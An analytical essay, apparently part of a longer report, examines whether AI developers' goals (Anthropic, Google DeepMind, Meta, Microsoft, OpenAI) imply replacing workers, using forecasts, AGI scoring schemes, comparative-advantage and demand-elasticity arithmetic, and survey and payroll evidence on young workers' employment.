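The phrase came from an essay largely about curing diseases, but it also took on a more military meaning. In January 2026, Amodei asked what a national security adviser should think if a literal country of geniuses appeared. It might attack others, or a dictator might control it. Even if it traded peacefully, it could cause mass unemployment by being so much more productive than everyone else. Fortune (2026) led its coverage with the security threat. In June, Amodei divided up the 100 million geniuses to argue that democracies should keep advanced chips from their rivals. He assigned ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence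 and general science, "and so on".

### The forecast for entry-level office jobs

In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he expected unemployment of 10% to 20%, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* reported that in a television interview in November 2025, he named finance, consulting and technology as vulnerable and thought AI would first augment junior staff and later replace them.

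The forecast is hard to test because it runs until 2030 and Amodei switches between "displace" and "disrupt". AI that takes over half of a junior analyst's tasks disrupts her job but doesn't displace her if she stays on. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats this as contradicting Amodei's warning, but it doesn't yet, and Amodei himself had agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing workers at that point. McCrory's finding does make the early end of the forecast range look too pessimistic.

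Economists accused Amodei of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He accepts that there isn't, but expects AI to be good at the new work too. He also argues that AI will affect similar jobs at the same time. A graduate who can't find work in finance could normally try consulting or law, which need similar general abilities, but she would have no obvious alternative if AI were good at all three.

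He also expects the change to be unusually fast. He writes that in two years models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming behind Anthropic's products at 90%. Amodei adds that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing and deciding what to build. The example is therefore good evidence of how fast AI takes over tasks, but not of how fast it takes over whole jobs.

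His most troubling argument is that AI is overtaking people in order of ability, starting with the least able. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people could retrain. If AI overtakes less able people at nearly everything, retraining won't help them, and he fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". The argument depends on AI improving fairly evenly across tasks, as he believes it does. The gap between GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index suggests that progress has been much less even.

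Amodei has become less confident in the argument from comparative advantage, which is that people can still earn a living from whatever they are least bad at, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose AI is 1,000 times as productive as the bookkeeper at entering bills and 100 times as productive at chasing late payments. She should chase payments, because an hour of that work saves a hundredth of an hour of AI time, while an hour of entering bills saves only a thousandth. But if AI costs $5 an hour, she saves five cents, which is less than it would cost to explain the task to her.

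The result depends heavily on the price of AI. If computing power were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $5,000, her hour would be worth $50. In 2024 Amodei thought comparative advantage might keep the human economy going even a little past the arrival of powerful AI, and that people might keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. In 2026 he stressed that the logic of comparative advantage starts to break down when AI is thousands of times as productive, and he doubted that robots would lag behind for long. He may be right in the long run, but he doesn't estimate how much computing power would be left for less valuable work while millions of copies were doing valuable research.

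Anthropic used milder language in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. It wrote that AI may bring economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In January, Amodei had argued that AI differs from earlier technologies in kind as well as magnitude.

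### Remedies

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wants to steer customers towards using AI to produce more. He also wants better data on displacement, and Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude. He asks employers to find new roles for staff, and suggests that very rich companies might one day keep paying people whose work they no longer need. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But Amodei thinks a problem this large will ultimately require government action, including higher taxes on the rich and perhaps on AI companies.

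In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside his essay of the same name, set out what the US government should do at different levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, incentives to keep staff, investment accounts that can hold stakes in AI companies |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit sectors, incentives to spread job cuts over time |
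| Unprecedented | New taxes to pay for basic income, public investment funds or shared ownership |

Wage insurance shows why the proposals change as unemployment rises. If the bookkeeper earned $30 an hour and can find only a job that pays $20, full insurance would pay her the missing $10. This encourages her to take the new job and start learning it. But it doesn't help her if there is no new job, so Anthropic proposes income support in the worst case.

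Anthropic also announced $350 million of its own funding, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program. The total is about 2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and would pay 7,000 people $50,000 each for one year. The money can help governments learn which policies work, but the policies themselves would need far larger sums of public funding. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day the proposals appeared in the news, President Trump was already talking about AI companies "giving back" to the public.

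### Warning of job losses while building the cause

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised about $93.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games* saw an irony in investors investing heavily in a technology that its makers say could upend employment. The charge against Amodei is that he predicts powerful AI will cost many people their jobs while he runs a company that is trying to build it.

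Amodei's first reply is about his intentions. He wrote in June 2026 that we should do everything we can to minimize or prevent lasting displacement, "not to bring it about", and that he warns of it so that others can prepare. Anthropic said, "We are not seeking job displacement." This answers critics who think he wants people to lose their jobs, but most critics don't need to claim that. A factory owner who knows that his waste will kill the fish in a river is responsible for their deaths even if he doesn't want them to die. Amodei also concedes that lasting job loss may be an intrinsic property of a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly, in which case Anthropic can't simply design the technology to avoid it.

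His stronger reply is that refusing to build powerful AI would achieve little. Amodei argued in January that if one company stopped, others would build it "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But "nearly as fast" still implies some delay, and even a short one could matter to workers. If a million people who earn $50,000 a year kept their jobs for three extra months, they would earn another $12.5 billion. Amodei describes his own remedies as ways to buy time, so he can hardly treat a delay as worthless. But a delay would also postpone any cures and might let a less careful developer take the lead. His reply therefore gives Anthropic a reason to keep developing powerful AI, but not to develop it as fast as it can.

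Amodei favors slowing down somewhat if others do the same. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. On his reading, Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. The argument therefore supports rules that bind all of them, which Anthropic says it wants, but it is a weak justification for any one developer to keep going before such rules exist.

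Amodei's last reply is that Anthropic always does as much as it can to help customers find new sources of revenue and do more with the staff they have. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company has unusual freedom to do this because its founders keep control and public shareholders will have no say in how it is run. Outsiders could check Amodei's claim if Anthropic published how many of its large customers employ fewer people a year after they start using Claude.

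## Goals stated without replacing workers

Some developers describe their goals without comparing AI with workers. Google DeepMind's leaders define AGI by mental abilities, while Meta, Microsoft and, more recently, OpenAI promise AI that will help people do what they want. These goals sound less threatening to the bookkeeper at the building firm than a system that "outperforms humans" at paid work. But the wording helps her only if it stops a developer from building or selling something that could put her out of work.

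### Everything a human mind can do

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he explained that he means "all" literally. An AGI would have to be able to produce a new theory as original as Einstein's general relativity, or a new genre of art. Solving problems that mathematicians have already posed wouldn't be enough. Hassabis would also add "physical intelligence", since people control their bodies far better than robots do. In January 2026 he thought such a system was five to ten years away.

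Kantrowitz suggested this sounded more like superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have done these things. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But a system that could match both Einstein at physics and Mozart at music would be beyond any individual, even if each of its abilities were human.

Hassabis considers learning almost the defining feature of AGI. Today's models learn during training, but he said nobody had yet found a way to update the model itself so that it keeps learning afterwards. A drop-in AI worker would also need to keep learning, so a developer that never mentions jobs may still have to solve a problem that prevents AI from doing them.

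His own researchers use a much easier standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, covers ten mental faculties, including attention, memory, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). It compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median adult at all ten and still be far from able to discover general relativity.

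### Scoring AI against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of how human abilities fit together, based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

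| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is old for this field, so its total score is a poor guide to current models and less interesting than its uneven scores on individual abilities. It earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with requests such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A user can make up for the missing memory by giving the model a record of the discussion, which was also Aschenbrenner's plan for onboarding an AI worker.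 Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context.

A total score can hide a serious weakness. A system with no long-term memory could still score 90, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because a severe deficit in one usually impairs a person as a whole.

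A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is one way to penalize a weak spot. GPT-5's score would then be 0 instead of 57, because it gets zero for storing memories. A single point there would raise its score to 49, so this method exaggerates small differences near zero.

### Whether such a system would meet the charter definition

A system that met Hassabis's definition would almost certainly meet OpenAI's charter definition too. It would match the best people in every field, so it would outperform most people who work in them. It could also plan years ahead without help and do physical work. His definition is therefore harder to meet than the charter's, although it doesn't mention work.

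A system that scored 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure might not meet the charter definition. It would only have to match a well-educated adult, and it might not be autonomous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this kind of definition leaves out autonomy and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. The score also leaves out physical skills and specialist knowledge. Like a well-educated adult who has never kept books, the system couldn't prepare a sales-tax return on its first day.

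The system might fall short of the charter definition when it first scored 100, but it could learn enough to meet it a year or two later, at least for desk work. Suppose a person needs 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to learn bookkeeping. A system that learned at the same rate without stopping would need 12 weeks. Its developer could then copy it for every firm that wanted a bookkeeper and train another copy in payroll or insurance.

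AI could also meet the charter definition without a score of 100, for example if a thousand specialized systems together covered most paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define "Replacement AI" separately, as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labor economically obsolete. It is one of several kinds of AI they list, some of which they think could arrive before AGI. They warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly recommends testing systems on real work, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, to predict economic effects.

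### What a goal rules out

A developer's goal differs in substance from a work-based one if it rules out at least one system, product or use that the work-based goal would allow. To protect jobs, it also has to rule out something that threatens them. Suppose the owner of the building firm wants to buy an AI agent so that he can do without a bookkeeper. The goal would protect the bookkeeper's job only if it gave the developer a reason to refuse the sale.

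Hassabis's definition of AGI describes what a system can do and places no limits on its use. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Spark, an agent unveiled in May 2026, already drafts emails and manages calendars, and that Hassabis calls such agents a "practice run" for AGI.

The test is strict because a company could serve every customer who asks and still put most of its effort into products unrelated to replacing workers.

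### Meta's personal superintelligence

In Meta's July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg contrasted his goal with that of unnamed others in the industry, who he said wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", with humanity living on "a dole of its output". His contrast conflates who directs the AI with what they use it for. If the owners of 10,000 building firms each tell a personal agent to keep their books, AI has automated the bookkeeping without central direction.

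Zuckerberg argues in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than automation, and he predicts that it will increase employment over time. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI automates work faster than it helps people learn to do new things. He expects a much harder transition if the companies focused on automating knowledge work take the lead.

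His most interesting argument is that computing power will always be limited, so using it to automate a job means giving up something else. If an hour of computing saves $30 on bookkeeping but produces $200 of value when it helps invent a drug, it should go to the drug. But once the best research projects have all the computing they can use, another hour may be worth only $25 to them, and bookkeeping becomes the better use. Meta and its rivals are building data centers as fast as they can, so this protection for jobs will weaken as computing becomes more plentiful.

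Meta also plans to auction computing power to people who want more than the free version offers. An auction favors whoever can make or save the most money, so an employer who can save $30 outbids a bookkeeper who would pay $5 for help starting a business, though she would still have her free agent.

Zuckerberg's goal gives Meta no reason to refuse the owner of the building firm. The owner is an individual with a goal, and Meta wants its agents to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. A company with its own view about jobs would have more reason to refuse him. Zuckerberg looks forward to small numbers of people running companies "at significant scale" with agents. He also expects many more companies, so total employment need not fall. If two-person firms replaced ten firms with 100 employees each, 500 of them would keep the total at 1,000 jobs,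 while 300 would reduce it to 600.

Personal AI can also replace workers without an employer's involvement. Meta promises everyone the kind of tutor that only some parents can now afford. Suppose ten families out of 100 pay for a human tutor. If all 100 get an AI tutor and six of the ten cancel their lessons, 90 families gain a tutor they didn't have before, and human tutors lose 60% of their work. The same could happen to personal trainers, or to lawyers if everyone had the "superintelligent lawyer" that Zuckerberg imagines.

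He thinks the most dangerous course for keeping control of AI would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. His goal rules that out, while a work-based definition of AGI would allow it. This difference concerns who has power over AI rather than who has a job. He also allows an exception, since Meta would let AI direct some computing power toward improving itself, as long as people directed the large majority.

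Meta's examples of what it is building support its claim to be different. Zuckerberg describes an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Osmonbekov contrasts these home uses with the office agents of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sherry Turkle, an MIT researcher who studies people's relationships with technology, told her that Zuckerberg would "delegate things that other people savor". Work-based definitions of AGI would not cover AI taking over part of what parents do with their children, because parents aren't paid for it.

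Meta's advertising business also lets it build AI without selling employers a way to cut payroll. PPC Land noticed that Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay never mentions advertising, although Meta's advertising revenue of $59.36 billion in a quarter pays for the computing he describes. But Meta's dependence on advertisers is a reason to doubt that its agents will always put the user first. Meta has also cut its own staff, and Osmonbekov links the layoffs to the company's AI push. That doesn't show that AI took over the jobs, since a company may cut staff to pay for data centers.

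### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, proposes another alternative in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He wants very advanced AI that always serves people. It would mostly consist of specialized systems with limited autonomy "instead of being designed to beat all humans at all tasks". He writes that it should "support and grow human roles, not take them away". In an announcement the same day, quoted by TelecomTalk, he described it as AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

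This goal rules out more than Meta's. The charter definition requires a "highly autonomous" system, and Suleyman rejects systems with "high degrees of autonomy". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed, it will have a disastrous impact* reported that Suleyman repeated this position in September 2026, writing that Microsoft would "happily trade some autonomy for control". Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'* reported that he also criticized proposals to let AI own assets and trade as a legal person. His position would therefore rule out a company that an AI system owned and ran for its own purposes.

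But these limits are about keeping AI under control, which does little to protect a bookkeeper's job. Her employer would prefer an obedient system with no goals of its own to one that might not follow his instructions. Specialization doesn't protect her either, because he only needs a system that keeps books.

Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered many more expensive tests. The cases are much harder than those doctors see on a normal day, and diagnosis is only part of their job, but the system still outperforms people at a task they are paid for. Suleyman expects doctors to welcome the support. A hospital could use the system to help its doctors see more patients, or to employ fewer doctors.

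To enforce its promise to "support and grow human roles", Microsoft would have to object when the hospital cut jobs and refuse the building firm's owner. Suleyman's essay contains no rule for customers that would have this effect, and he may not even expect them to behave as he hopes. According to a Fortune headline listed alongside *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025), Microsoft's AI chief predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Headlines tend to exaggerate, and a forecast isn't a goal. Still, anyone who expects automation on that scale would need more than a statement of intent to prevent it. Microsoft's goal therefore passes the test for systems, but there is no evidence yet that it passes for uses that eliminate people's jobs.

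### OpenAI's June 2026 plan

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 8 June 2026) lists three goals for OpenAI: to create an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth, and provide a "personal AGI" for every person in the world. Altman and Pachocki write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They say AI should not replace "human judgment about what matters", and that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing".

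Altman and Pachocki don't define AGI in the plan. If a personal AGI is what the charter describes, everyone would own a system that outperforms people at most paid work. The bookkeeper's AGI could then keep the building firm's books, but the firm's owner would have one too and wouldn't need to pay for hers. She might use it to start a business or manage her own affairs better, but she couldn't earn a living by selling its work to people who have their own.

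OpenAI wants to automate research and speed up the economy but not to automate everything. These aims can look contradictory, but the best defense is that OpenAI can do a great deal of the first two without automating everything. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity, which spared rural Americans much of their hardest housework and left them to choose what to do with their time. The automated researcher is supposed to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", so people could choose the questions while AI ran the experiments. There is also a safety argument for building it. Making sure AI does what people intend is a hard research problem, and Altman and Pachocki believe their researchers will need AI's help to solve it in time.

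Critics can reply that this defense makes the disclaimer almost empty. People who worry about their jobs are worried about AI that does 95% of the work, and the plan allows that. If deciding what is worth doing takes one hour of a 40-hour week and AI does the other 39, output would have to grow 40-fold to keep total hours of human work the same. Deciding what is worth doing also isn't necessarily a job. In the building firm, the owner does most of it, and nobody pays people to decide what to do with their own lives.

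The goal of faster research also creates pressure to reduce the human role. If AI completes a research project in a day and people take a week to choose the next one, their decision takes up seven-eighths of the total time. A company that wants faster research will be tempted to let AI choose. Altman and Pachocki recognize that competition creates incentives that are hard to escape, and they want an international organization that could slow development when necessary. According to The Decoder, this is in some tension with the company's ambitious goals.

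On balance, the plan is consistent, but it promises less than many readers will think. It commits OpenAI to keeping people in charge, not to keeping them in work. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* pointed out that OpenAI filed confidential papers for its stock market listing on the same day, which made the plan read more like public relations. The timing is a good reason to look at the company's products and policies as well, though it doesn't make the plan insincere.

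By the test, the plan rules out a system that chooses an organization's aims without human direction, which level 5 on OpenAI's old scale would allow. It doesn't rule out the sale to the building firm, where the owner decides he wants his books kept without a bookkeeper and the agent keeps them. OpenAI has built some products for this kind of work. In July 2026 it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that automates presentations and longer office tasks, according to Osmonbekov. The Decoder reports that another OpenAI business, DeployCo, sends engineers into companies to build AI into the way they work. Customers could use either to augment their staff or to replace some of them.

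OpenAI's policy proposals suggest that it expects considerable disruption. In a public policy agenda published five days before the plan, OpenAI (2026) supported training for workers and free access to ChatGPT. It also said it was working towards a more ambitious program that might include public wealth funds, stronger safety nets and portable benefits, which workers keep when they change employers. OpenAI can prepare for job losses without wanting them, but these measures would be less urgent if it expected a personal AGI to be enough to protect people's incomes.

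A developer that wanted its goal to protect jobs could, for example, require in its contracts that every workplace agent have a named employee who directs it and already does that kind of work. The building firm could then buy an agent for its bookkeeper to direct, but not to replace her. The developer would lose sales. The condition might also keep some people in jobs with little left to do, and it wouldn't stop a larger firm from giving one bookkeeper the work of ten. But the goal would then rule out a specific use of agents, and outsiders could check whether the developer enforced the condition.

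## Does outperforming people at work imply replacing them?

An employer can own a machine that outperforms his staff and still keep all of them. Getting from "AI outperforms people at most paid work" to "people lose that work" takes four premises:

1. Developers build systems that outperform people at the work in question.
2. The systems cost less than people for the same result.
3. Employers use them instead of people, not alongside them.
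4. Nothing outside the developer, such as a law, prevents this.

If all four are true of bookkeeping at the building firm, the bookkeeper loses her job. OpenAI's charter definition covers only the first, since it doesn't mention prices, employers or laws. By that definition, AGI could exist while she still keeps the books, perhaps because the system costs $500 an hour to run. So the goal of building AGI doesn't logically commit OpenAI to replacing her.

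Replacement could still be very likely, because the premises tend to come true together. A very cheap system, for example, gives employers a reason to do without people and a reason to lobby against any law that stops them. If each of the four premises has a 70% chance, multiplying them gives 24%, which is too low because it treats them as independent.

### Good enough and cheap enough

Current systems can't yet do most whole jobs. The best models match professionals on most GDPval tasks but complete fewer than one in six Remote Labor Index projects. Part of the problem is reliability, which most tests don't measure. Arvind Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to test AI agents. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he gave the example of an agent that is right 70% of the time.

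Suppose that agent enters 200 bills a month for the building firm and gets 70% of them right. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of bill, the owner can give it those 140 and leave the other 60 to the bookkeeper. If it might fail on any bill, someone has to check all 200, so the agent doesn't save much time. Narayanan's team tested models that three frontier developers had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

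Price is a smaller obstacle for most firms, though heavy use of AI is expensive. Inc. Russia (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a financial platform that tracks payments by more than 85,000 US companies. In October 2026, the median company spent $16.32 per employee on AI. The median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200 per employee, nearly twice the bookkeeper's monthly earnings of about $5,200 at $30 an hour. But the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a single month. If it kept falling at that rate for a year, it would be down 94%, though one month is too short to establish a trend.

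Comparing costs "for the same result" also means counting the cost of checking the model's work. Even if the model were free, the average review in the GDPval experiment would cost $54.50 at the bookkeeper's wage. Sometimes a machine can't supply the same result at any price, because the customer is paying for a person to do the work. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 23% of small businesses surveyed said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person.

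### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at everything, people will still have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that they give up less other work to do it than AI does.

Suppose an hour of AI costs $5 and produces either 10 reports or 40 designs, while a person can produce either two reports or one design in an hour.

| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Designs given up for each report |
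|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose AI writes reports five times as fast as a person and makes designs 40 times as fast. In the time it takes to write one report, AI could make four designs, while a person could make only half of one, so people should write the reports. Say a firm needs 200 reports and has 100 hours of AI time and 100 hours of human time. If AI writes the reports in 20 hours, it can make 3,200 designs in the other 80 while people make 100, for a total of 3,300. If people write the reports instead, AI can make 4,000 designs, which is 700 more.

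AI can write the two reports she writes in an hour in 12 minutes, which costs $1 at $5 an hour. An employer who can buy as much AI time as he wants at that price would pay her no more than $1 an hour to write reports. Designing would pay even less, at most 12.5 cents an hour. Comparative advantage therefore gives her a role but not a living wage, and she may not get the role either, since a minimum wage would make it illegal to pay her so little.

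AI would also make many goods cheaper, so $1 might buy more than it does now. At these prices, it buys two reports. But it won't buy much housing, because rent depends on land, which AI can't produce.

The result changes when computing power is scarce. If every available AI hour is spent making designs that sell for $5 each, an hour of AI is worth $200, and a firm that uses one to write reports instead gives up that much. A person who writes reports a fifth as fast as the AI can earn at most a fifth of the price of an AI hour, so she could earn up to $40 for the two reports she writes in an hour. To earn $15 an hour, she needs AI to cost at least $75 an hour.

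Wages in this example depend on how fast demand for computing power grows relative to supply, and on AI not improving at the task she does. If AI learned to write 20 reports an hour at the same price, her maximum wage would halve. Anyone who relies on comparative advantage to protect people's incomes therefore has to argue that computing power will stay scarce, as well as that trade benefits both sides.

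### Nine tasks out of ten

Premise 3 is that employers use AI instead of people. This can be true even when AI can't do the whole job, because a firm can keep one worker to do the rest alongside AI and use AI instead of nine others.

If AI does nine of ten equal tasks, each worker can produce ten times as much, so employment falls unless sales also grow tenfold. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI costs almost nothing, competition forces firms to pass all their savings on to customers, and *e* is the same at every price. The price then falls to a tenth of what it was, sales grow by a factor of 10ᵉ, and employment changes by a factor of 10ᵉ⁻¹.

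If *e* is 0.5, sales roughly triple and about a third of the jobs remain. If it is 1, employment doesn't change. If it is 1.5, sales grow 32-fold and employment triples. Bookkeeping probably has a low elasticity, because a firm needs only one set of accounts, however cheap they are. Software may have a high one. Narayanan says that each new generation of programming tools made programmers nearly ten times as productive, while their numbers grew about 10,000-fold. He also points to radiologists, whose numbers have grown although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly disappear in five years.

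These cases show that demand can grow enough, but not that it usually does, since in farming it didn't. The tenth task could also pay badly. As the bottleneck, it limits how much everybody else can produce, so a firm will pay well for it if few people can do it. But if the nine bookkeepers who lost their jobs can all do it, they will compete for the one job left.

Real gains in output may fall far short of tenfold, because work passes through several stages and people still do some of them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the AI tools combined, including agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180% more commits (saved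 batches of code changes), but worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that people can use).

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how badly AI's output substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. To see how strong a limit this is, take one stage of production where AI's output, *A*, and human effort, *H*, start at 1 and matter equally. The standard formula for the stage's output at this elasticity is

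(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%, because people can review only so much code. The equal weights are an assumption, but the gain is limited for any weights as long as the elasticity is below 1.

Narayanan gives a similar explanation. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. Writing code was about a third of the work. If AI wrote all the code, an engineer could produce at most 1.5 times as much.

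This threatens programmers' jobs less than a tenfold gain would, but some could still lose them. If each developer publishes 30% more releases, an employer could publish the same number with 23% fewer developers. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release, so demand hasn't yet grown along with supply. The apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where demand may well have grown.

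### What employers report

Few employers say that AI has reduced their staff. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) covers a national survey of US firms from November 2025 to January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks, and 2% of firms reported AI-related cuts in employment. Cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business and spent more on it. Once those differences were accounted for, workers' own use of AI for their tasks had no clear link to cuts. This pattern suggests that the 2% figure may partly reflect how little most firms had done with AI.

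*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase. In a country with 100 million employees, a 0.7% cut would mean 700,000 fewer jobs.

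Surveys about layoffs will miss many of the effects. The small businesses in PYMNTS's survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay somebody off. Suppose the building firm doubles its business and gives the extra work to software instead of a second bookkeeper. It hasn't replaced anyone, but it employs one fewer person than it otherwise would have. If surveyed, the owner might truthfully say that AI hasn't changed his workforce. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 84% of AI users in a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses gave that answer, while 6% had cut staff and 5% had added positions.

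Companies that announce layoffs, by contrast, have a reason to overstate AI's role. Narayanan says that in every case his team examined where a company blamed AI, the company was under financial pressure and AI was a convenient excuse. Employers' statements are therefore weak evidence that AI is or isn't replacing workers, and payroll records are better evidence.

### The gap for young workers

The strongest sign of replacement so far is in young people's employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", which measures how much of the work AI could help with or do, and follows workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

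Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so 19% isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI.

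Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by 6%. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it for help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

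This is what replacement would look like if employers replaced people gradually, by not filling junior jobs. But remote work affected the same jobs at about the same time, and Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that the decline in junior hiring has more to do with remote work than with AI. Junior workers need supervision and learn by watching their colleagues. Both are harder remotely, so experienced hires look like better value.

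Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. On its own, exposure to AI predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. By 2025 the share had dropped about five percentage points further in highly exposed occupations than in slightly exposed ones. Exposure to remote work, on its own, predicted about the same fall. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

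The effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Jobs where only one is a factor help distinguish them. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) gives the example of lawyers, who can work remotely but are less exposed to AI, and junior hiring of lawyers has been weak. Receptionists are highly exposed to AI but have to work on site, and hiring has held up better. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, which also counts against AI as the only cause.

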